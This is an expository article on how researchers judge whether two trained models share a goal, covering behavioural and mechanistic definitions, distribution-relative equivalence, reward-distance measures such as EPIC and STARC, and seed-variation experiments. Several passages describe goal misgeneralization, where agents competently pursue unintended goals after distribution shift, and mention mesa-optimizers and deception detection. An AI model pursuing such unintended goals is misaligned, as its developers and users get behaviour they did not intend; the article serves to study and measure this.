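# Which inputs decide whether two trained models have the same goal

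## Goals, behaviour and the inputs on which models are compared

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has fitted to examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often describe such a model by its goal, the outcome its behaviour seems to aim for. They may want to know whether two models have the same goal, or whether one model has the goal its developers intended. Two models can behave the same way on every training example but differently on other inputs, so the answer depends on which inputs researchers use to compare them.

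*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will take the same paths throughout training. They will take different paths in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

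### Training and what it leaves open

The models compared here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, for example from an image to a label or from a game screen to a move. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps so that the outputs score better on a set of examples, the training data. In reinforcement learning the score is a reward, a number that the model's actions earn in some environment. A trained model's policy is the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs or actions. A policy can involve chance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines it as a function from everything the system observes to a probability for each possible decision.

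The training data are a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which come from the same distribution but played no part in training. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a good held-out score supports a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because this guarantee is about an average, the model can still make mistakes on rare inputs. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, when the model later meets data from a different distribution. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores, and shows that such models can behave very differently once in use.

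*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a model's weights that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Chance and inductive bias determine which one training produces. Inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to produce one solution than another that fits the data equally well. The chance comes from the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, such as the initial weights. Two training runs that differ only in the seed can produce different models.

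### Reading a goal from behaviour

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour alone. A model's behaviour in a setting is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model as performing the corresponding task well there, without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal or desire to pursue it. Because the definition refers to a setting, they distinguish train goals from test goals, and a model can have several of each. The maze agent has at least two train goals, reaching doors and reaching red things. A distinguishing input is one on which two candidate goals require different behaviour, such as a maze with blue doors for this pair. Distinguishing inputs reveal goal misgeneralization, which is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal after a distribution shift even though the training feedback was correct. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement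 Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a video-game agent to fetch a coin. After they moved the coin, the agent ran to the end of the level.

The behavioural reading derives from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system's behaviour appears to optimise its behavioural objective, and they concede that almost anything has one. For example, a bottle cap perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but attributing that goal to it only restates behaviour already observed.

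A harder problem is that behaviour depends on a system's beliefs and abilities as well as its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. Someone watching a dog can largely take its drives for granted and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the drives and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

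Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one affects the patients in its training environment. Two different causal models of the disease fit those data perfectly. Some patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under the first causal model, treatment 1 succeeds in four fifths of these patients and treatment 0 in one fifth. Under the second, treatment 0 succeeds in four fifths and treatment 1 in two fifths. Two systems with these different causal models could both aim at the best outcome, agree on every training patient and prescribe opposite treatments to the patients on the second drug. A disagreement outside the training data is therefore evidence of different goals only if the observer has some reason to think the systems' beliefs match.

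Limited ability can also make it hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grid mazes to a goal square. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew and the walls became denser. A wrong turn in a hard maze could mean that the agent was not pursuing the goal, but it could just as easily mean that the maze was too hard.

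Arghal and colleagues' tests with keys are more informative. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key every time, as any agent heading for the goal square would have to. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In another maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. The mazes with a locked door could not have revealed this attraction to keys. The mazes without one do not settle what the agent's goal is either, because an agent that cared only about the goal square would pick up a useless key in fewer than 17% of runs, while one that collected keys for their own sake would do so more often.

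### Reading a goal from mechanism

The alternative is to look inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. If a trained network is an optimizer, they call this objective its mesa-objective. Whether a network has a mesa-objective depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its inputs and outputs.

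*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) likewise treats a goal as a representation that orients behaviour, and adds that goals combine. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured. But merging the best policy for one goal with the best policy for another need not give the best policy for both together, so an observer who knows only the two policies may be unable to say what an agent with the joint goal would do.

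On the mechanistic reading, the door-seeker and the red-seeker have different goals even if neither ever meets a blue door, because the definition does not depend on any set of inputs. Evan Hubinger argued in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that a mechanistic definition also supports arguments that a behavioural one cannot, such as those about how likely training is to produce a given kind of model.

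Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that very different internals can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but this is only one interpretation of the result, and a broad one to base on toy networks. Running the networks on data from one of the two tasks would presumably have shown which task many of them had learned.

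Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection, which applies to both readings, is that an observer can always divide a goal more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They infer that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Comparing models requires only the weaker conclusion that anyone who says two models share a goal should specify how finely they are distinguishing goals.

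Arghal and colleagues had more success with internal activations, the intermediate values a network computes before producing an output. From these they decoded a coarse map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square. But their instructions had told the agent where to go, so finding the target inside the model doesn't show what the model would pursue under other instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that research on machine cognition relies mostly on behavioural evidence, and that evidence from internals is mostly absent for language models acting as agents. Anyone comparing two such models today will therefore work mainly from behaviour, and has to choose which inputs to compare them on.

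Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that two networks whose outputs differ must also differ somewhere inside, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. However, networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar internals. Close agreement on one set of inputs also does not imply agreement in general, because those inputs may have been easy.

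### Equivalence relative to a distribution and a tolerance

The behavioural question has an exact form. Let f and g be two policies, let D be a probability distribution over inputs, and let d(f(x), g(x)) measure how much the two outputs differ on an input x. Then f and g are behaviourally equivalent relative to D and ε when

E[d(f(x), g(x))] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

The left-hand side is the expected disagreement, and the tolerance ε is how much disagreement still counts as agreement. If the outputs are labels, d can be 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, and the expected disagreement is then the probability that the two models conflict. Klabunde and colleagues estimate this probability by running both models on N inputs and dividing the number of conflicting predictions by N. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows one conflict in a hundred inputs. To check whether a model has the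 intended goal, take g to be a policy that pursues that goal perfectly.

*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) has a similar definition, in which two policies are equivalent only with respect to a stated set of probes. Under either definition, if f and g differ on 1% of inputs and g and h differ on 1%, then f and h may differ on 2%. Policies are therefore guaranteed to fall into non-overlapping classes only when the tolerance is zero.

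There are three main candidates for D. The training distribution is the easiest to sample. The deployment distribution, which covers the inputs a model receives in use, matters more to the people affected, but developers have to forecast it. The third candidate is every possible input. An average is awkward for this candidate because it requires a weight for each input and can hide a serious disagreement among many trivial ones. The usual definition is a worst case, which requires d(f(x), g(x)) to stay within ε for every x. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses this type of definition to check that a network still behaves like the original after engineers have removed some of its weights. The paper's definition also specifies a set of inputs over which the condition must hold.

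### An example with four inputs

Suppose only four inputs exist. A and B occur in training, C occurs only in deployment, and Z never occurs. A policy gives each input an output of 0 or 1, so a string of four digits describes it completely: 0110 means 0 on A, 1 on B, 1 on C and 0 on Z. There are 2⁴ = 16 policies. With zero tolerance, they fall into the following classes.

| Inputs that count | Classes | Policies in each class |
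|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 8 | 2 |
| A, B, C, Z | 16 | 1 |

The policies 0100, 0101, 0110 and 0111 are identical on the training inputs. Comparing them on C as well splits them into two pairs, and adding Z separates all four.

The classes nest only because each set of inputs contains the one before it. If deployment instead included B and C but not A, 0100 and 1100 would agree in deployment but disagree in training, while 0100 and 0110 would do the reverse. Neither comparison would then be stricter than the other.

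A positive tolerance can also break the nesting. The policies 0100 and 1100 differ only on A. Their expected disagreement is 1/2 if training draws A and B equally often, but 1/4 if all four inputs are weighted equally. At a tolerance of 0.3, they therefore count as different on the training inputs and equivalent on the larger set. A worst-case comparison avoids this problem, because two policies that differ by at most ε on every input also differ by at most ε on average under any distribution.

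Suppose the intended policy is 0110 and training succeeds completely, so the model gives 0 on A and 1 on B. If only A and B count, the model has the intended goal. If C also counts, only two of the four policies that training could have returned have that goal, and if Z counts as well, only one does.

A goal's simplicity also depends on which inputs are used to compare models. One crude measure is the share of all policies that count as pursuing the goal, with a larger share meaning a simpler goal. For 0110, the share is 4/16, 2/16 or 1/16 depending on the inputs compared, so picking out its class takes 2, 3 or 4 bits. For real networks, researchers measure volumes of weight settings instead of counting policies. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a complexity measure that likewise depends on the distribution that generates the data.

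## What has to agree: scores, outputs or rewards

The definition of behavioural equivalence given above compares outputs. Developers more often compare scores, and researchers who study goals sometimes compare the reward functions that two models' behaviour appears to maximise. Two models can match on one of these and differ on another. Anyone who says two models have the same goal should therefore say what they compared and on which inputs.

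### Equal scores

A score is an average, so different sets of mistakes can produce the same score. Suppose two models that sort inputs into categories each get 90% of a test set right. They agree on every input if they make identical mistakes, but disagree on 20% of the inputs if their mistakes fall on entirely different ones. Equal scores guarantee equal outputs only when both models are perfect and each input has a single correct output.

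Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much models with similar scores can disagree. They compared a baseline classifier with every competing classifier whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of the baseline's. "Discrepancy" is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. "Ambiguity" is the share of cases for which at least one competitor gives a different prediction from the baseline. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports their figures for COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants in the United States reoffend. A competitor only 1% less accurate than the baseline could disagree with it on over 17% of predictions, and 44% of predictions could change depending on which model was chosen. Both measures count conflicts on the training data, so models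 can disagree this much without any distribution shift.

The same thing happens in language models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled because wrong answers changed more easily than right ones. For example, the largest Llama 2 model, compressed to 4 bits, changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones on a multiple-choice exam.

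Most flips occurred on questions where the model had given its two best options similar probabilities, so they look more like noise on close calls than a change of goal. But a developer who wants the compressed model to behave like the original cannot rely on accuracy alone. Dutta and colleagues recommend also measuring the distance between the two models directly.

### Equal outputs

Expected disagreement is one such distance. It suits models that return a single label or action, but a language model returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Comparing only the most probable tokens ignores the rest of the distribution. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the two models give token v the probabilities p(v) and q(v), then

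KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all tokens v.

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and researchers average it over many positions in a text. Another measure is total variation, ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of tokens.

These measures can disagree about which models are close. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The models prefer different tokens, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the first model instead gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the second gives 0.6 and 0.4, both prefer the same token, but the KL divergence is 0.46.

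Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how well each measure predicts changed decisions by comparing 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. At every position, each copy and its original received the same preceding text, and Felicio counted how often their most probable next tokens differed. This flip rate was close to total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

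KL divergence predicted flips less reliably than total variation did. For small changes, flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but the ratio between the two varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of these pairs, and the lower total variation in 1%. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and flips, but they calculated it on a single benchmark, so the two results are compatible. A KL tolerance that allows few flips on one set of inputs may allow many more on another.

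Agreement within a positive tolerance is not transitive, because small disagreements can add up. Under a 5% limit, if models f and g differ on 4% of inputs and g and h differ on a different 4%, both pairs pass, but f and h differ on 8% and fail. The tolerance alone does not determine whether g belongs with f or with h. If a developer approves each new version because it is within 5% of the last one, the model could disagree with the first version on every input after 20 updates.

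One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed reference model. Behavioural loss, for example, is the average difference between a model's outputs and the reference's on a chosen set of inputs. If two models each disagree with the reference on at most 5% of inputs, they disagree with each other on at most 10%. However, which models end up grouped together depends on the choice of reference.

Comparing outputs can also be too strict. Two agents that both seek a coin may take different routes to it, and they would fail an output comparison at every step where the routes differ. To treat them as having the same goal, an observer has to compare what each agent is trying to reach.

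### Equal rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a goal with a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A reward t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

Different reward functions can have the same optimal policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping or both. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted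 when it leaves, so over a whole run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping does not affect which policy is best.

Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies whatever the starting state and however actions affect the environment. Agreement in one environment is a much weaker condition. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, while it can. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

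Langosco and colleagues use existing terms for these two sources of ambiguity. "Representational unidentifiability" comes from changes, such as rescaling, that do not affect behaviour in any situation. "Experimental unidentifiability" arises when the observed behaviour is optimal for several reward functions whose optimal behaviour would differ in other situations. Goal misgeneralization can result from experimental unidentifiability, but not from rescaling.

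How much ambiguity remains depends on the data as well as the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved what an observer could learn about a reward function from unlimited data of several kinds. The table gives four of its results, all for a fixed environment.

| What the observer sees | What remains unknown about the reward |
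|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that leaves the optimal actions unchanged |
| A demonstrator that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible next states |
| Error-free rankings of complete runs | At least positive scaling, some potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Comparisons of all possible fragments of runs, with more errors on close pairs | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

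Errors are informative here because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another, while an error-free ranking shows only which is better. These results require the observer to know exactly how the errors depend on the reward, which is unrealistic for people. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no practical model of human behaviour will be completely accurate. An observer who infers a trained network's goal from its behaviour needs a similar model of the network's mistakes and faces a similar problem.

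Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless in training but matters when actions have different effects after deployment. Suppose an action leads to states X and Y equally often. Raising the reward for reaching X by 10 and lowering the reward for reaching Y by 10 leaves the action's average reward unchanged, so even knowing every action's long-run value exactly would not reveal the difference. But if the action always leads to X after deployment, its average reward differs by 10 between the two versions. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data don't determine how reward is divided among next states, a learned reward can fit the data perfectly in training and still give any average reward to actions whose effects have changed in deployment.

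### The EPIC distance and its coverage distribution

Gleave and colleagues also devised a way to measure the distance between two reward functions without training any policies. They call it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The calculation first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

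Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the reward for this transition and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts the average from the transition's reward, so the change cancels. The remaining terms cancel the effect of the potential of s′ and of any constant added to the reward.

The next step is to draw many transitions from a coverage distribution, the distribution of situations over which the rewards are compared, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change ρ, so this step removes differences in scale. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

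As a simple example that ignores shaping, suppose one reward for a video-game agent is 1 when the agent reaches a coin and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the agent reaches the right end of the level and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the two rewards are always equal in some situations and statistically independent in the rest, and that each reward is 1 at the same rate in both groups of situations. Their correlation is then 1 minus the share of situations in which they are independent.

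| Share of situations in which the rewards are independent | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.71 |

Every row uses the same reward functions. Changing only the coverage distribution moves the distance from 0 to 0.71. Because the distance is calculated with a square root, a few informative situations have a large effect. The distance is also relative to how much the rewards vary. If each reward equals 1 in only 1% of situations, the rewards in the second row differ in about 0.04% of situations, but the distance is still 0.10. A tolerance for expected disagreement therefore cannot simply be reused for EPIC.

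Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the reward an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the other reward function. The guarantee requires the coverage distribution to include every transition that either optimal policy makes, and it weakens if some of these transitions are too rare in the distribution. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but adding impossible ones also weakens the guarantee.

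They tested how much the coverage distribution matters in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They took transitions from an agent that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switched between the two. For four learned reward functions, the distance from the true reward varied by less than a factor of two across these distributions, and the ranking of the four stayed the same.

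They then designed a reward called Mirage to defeat the method. It matched the true reward except near one distant state, where it gave more reward than the goal did. The random agent and the expert rarely went there. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 under the random agent's coverage and 0.00005 under the expert's, so it appeared closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did. Under the mixture, the distance was 0.397. The mixture gave the right answer, since agents trained on Mirage earned an average true reward of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

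Very narrow coverage also distorted the distances between ordinary rewards. Under the random agent's coverage, the best learned reward was 0.036 from the true reward. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random agent to a small square that did not contain the goal, this distance rose to 0.705, and two of the other learned rewards appeared closer. EPIC tolerates moderate changes in coverage, but like any method that only queries the rewards on sampled transitions, it cannot detect a difference in situations that the coverage distribution leaves out.

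*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) makes two main criticisms of EPIC. First, EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same total. A policy can then lose most of the difference between those totals even though the EPIC distance is small. Second, EPIC can give a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order.

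An alternative is a family of distances called STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC). These distances use the environment's transition probabilities to remove potential shaping and differences in how a reward is divided among next states, then rescale the rewards and measure the gap between them. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower limits on the worst possible regret. In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

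STARC is harder to use when the deployment environment is unknown. Gleave and colleagues made EPIC independent of the transition probabilities so that it could cover transitions that are impossible in training but possible later. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues reply that researchers can use the transition probabilities of whichever environment interests them, since sampling from it is enough. This is reasonable if the environment can be sampled, but someone still has to choose it. Sampling can also give inaccurate estimates. In a simulated control task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9 instead of 0, although the estimates did put four altered rewards in the expected order of distance from the original.

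### Equal attributed goals

EPIC and STARC both take two known reward functions as input. A trained policy does not come with a reward function that describes its goal, and the reward used to train it may not describe that goal either. So an observer has to attribute a goal to the policy from its behaviour.

Shah and colleagues do this separately for training and testing, which gives a model's train goals and test goals. Two agents that always reach a coin at the right end of a level in training have both "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" among their train goals. If the coin is somewhere else during testing, one agent may have only "reach the coin" as a test goal and the other only "reach the right end". The agents then have the same train goals but different test goals.

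Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions in the test setting. The model must be capable of the intended goal, its behaviour must not be consistent with that goal, and its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal. They count a model as capable of a task if it needs little further tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. This definition of capability, which they call provisional, is meant to exclude models that fail because they can no longer do what their developers wanted.

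Langosco and colleagues give a probabilistic definition for reinforcement learning. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is a record of the states a policy visited and the actions it took. One explanation is that the policy is an "agent" pursuing some reward R. The other is that it is a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. The probability of the trajectory under the first explanation is

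p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over all candidate rewards R,

where η(R) is the prior probability of R, meaning its probability before the observer sees any behaviour. A similar sum over fixed rules gives p_dev(τ). A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ) there. Unlike Shah and colleagues, they do not require that the policy be capable of the intended goal.

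Langosco and colleagues checked this definition in a small grid where each candidate reward was for reaching one particular square. A policy that kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a probability above 0.999 of being an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. They acknowledge that the method is hard to extend beyond such cases, because useful priors over goals are difficult to specify and the sums become too large to calculate.

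The same approach gives each candidate reward a posterior probability, which is its probability after the observer has seen the behaviour:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

Suppose an observer considers only two rewards, the coin and the right end, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the coin is at the right end in every training level, each training run is equally likely under both rewards, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 however many runs the observer watches. An observer who started at 0.9 and 0.1 would stay there too.

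A common choice is to make p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward of the run. Suppose the coin has moved, the agent runs past it to the end, and the coin and the end are equally easy to reach. This run is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the right-end reward as under the coin reward, so the probability of the right-end reward rises from 0.5 to 0.73. After five such runs it is 0.993. An observer can therefore justifiably attribute a different goal to the policy in testing than in training, even though the policy is the same.

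## Judging sameness on the training inputs

The training distribution is the most practical of the three candidates. Developers have samples from it and can usually collect more, so they can run both models on fresh samples and count the conflicts. They can also use this count to estimate an upper bound on how often the models would conflict on future inputs of the same kind. For example, if two models agree on all of 3,000 independent samples, a developer can be 95% confident that they conflict on less than about 0.1% of the distribution.

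Each training step also changes the weights based only on the model's outputs on training inputs, so two models with the same outputs on all of those inputs receive the same score. While every door is red, the door-seeking maze agent and the red-seeking one score the same. A developer could reasonably say that both agents learned everything they could from the mazes, and that any remaining difference is due to a poor choice of mazes.

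A drawback of judging sameness on the training inputs is that the two agents count as having the same goal. This matters in practice because researchers have produced many such pairs by running one training procedure several times.

### Underspecification and structural conflict

D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of models that a training procedure could return and that have close to the lowest possible expected error on the training distribution. A procedure is underspecified if F* contains many models.

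Other researchers call such a set a Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "empirical Rashomon set" for the models in it that a researcher obtains by retraining.

In a structural conflict, unlike in underspecification, the training data favour the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink. If a clinic used the network to help diagnose a lesion, doctors would not yet have marked it.

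Two identically trained models should have the same defect if the cause is a structural conflict, but one may fail where the other succeeds if the cause is underspecification. A comparison on training inputs can also reveal a structural conflict, since a policy that ignored the ink would disagree with the network on some training images. It may not reveal underspecification, because F* can contain both the intended policy and an unintended one.

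D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are susceptible, I are infected and the rest have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β measures how easily the disease spreads and D is the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

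dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I.

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from these equations, so the form of the model was right and only β and D were unknown. They estimated both by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Solutions with identical fits to the early counts predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which solution gradient descent returned. Epidemiologists resolve this ambiguity with information beyond the case counts, such as studies of how the virus develops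 in patients and how often people meet.

### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can list all the models in F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled some of them. They trained the same network repeatedly, changing only a small arbitrary choice, usually the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, evaluations on inputs chosen to check for a particular behaviour. They looked for large variation in the results that held-out scores did not predict and that reflected consistent differences between the models instead of chance.

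For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one set of pretrained weights. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower task. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the held-out images, and also ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

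| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, while changes in brightness had a much smaller effect. A copy's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would do on the corrupted images.

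D'Amour and colleagues also measured how often two copies gave an image different labels, which is the expected disagreement in the definition of behavioural equivalence. ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of held-out images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. Part of the increase comes from the kinds of object in ObjectNet, since disagreement on held-out images of those kinds of object was already 24.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for BiT.

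The evidence from medical imaging is weaker. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set, and the small number of such photographs did not easily explain the difference. Ten classifiers of skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation clearly exceeded sampling noise for only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

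For language they used BERT, an early language model. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, giving 100 models per task. In one task, the model decides which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on held-out text. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer, though a model could rely on stereotypes about occupations instead. Across the models, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed mattered about as much as changing the type. Choosing the most accurate of the 100 models would not have helped a developer avoid stereotypes, because accuracy and the gender correlation were almost unrelated.

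In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

The stress test contained sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it concludes from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on held-out data and on five kinds of sentence where this shortcut fails. Guessing would give 50% on the stress test.

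| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Sentences with subject and object swapped distinguish a rule based on grammar from one based on shared words. The copies differed widely in how far they followed each rule, but held-out accuracy did not reveal this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work which found that the copies that generalized better also occupied a separate region of weight space.

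On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of held-out examples from the training distribution, so comparing outputs would have separated a typical pair if the tolerance for disagreement were 5%, but not if it were 10%. The seed experiments are therefore strongest as evidence against comparing scores, and they leave open whether a strict comparison of outputs on training inputs would be enough.

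### Language models with nearly equal outputs

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that comparing models by their KL divergence from the training distribution can miss important differences, even though the comparison is very strict. A language model gives every text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. The KL divergence is an average over texts that occur in training, so it isn't affected by how a model continues a prompt that never occurs there. Two models can therefore match the training distribution perfectly and continue such a prompt in completely different ways.

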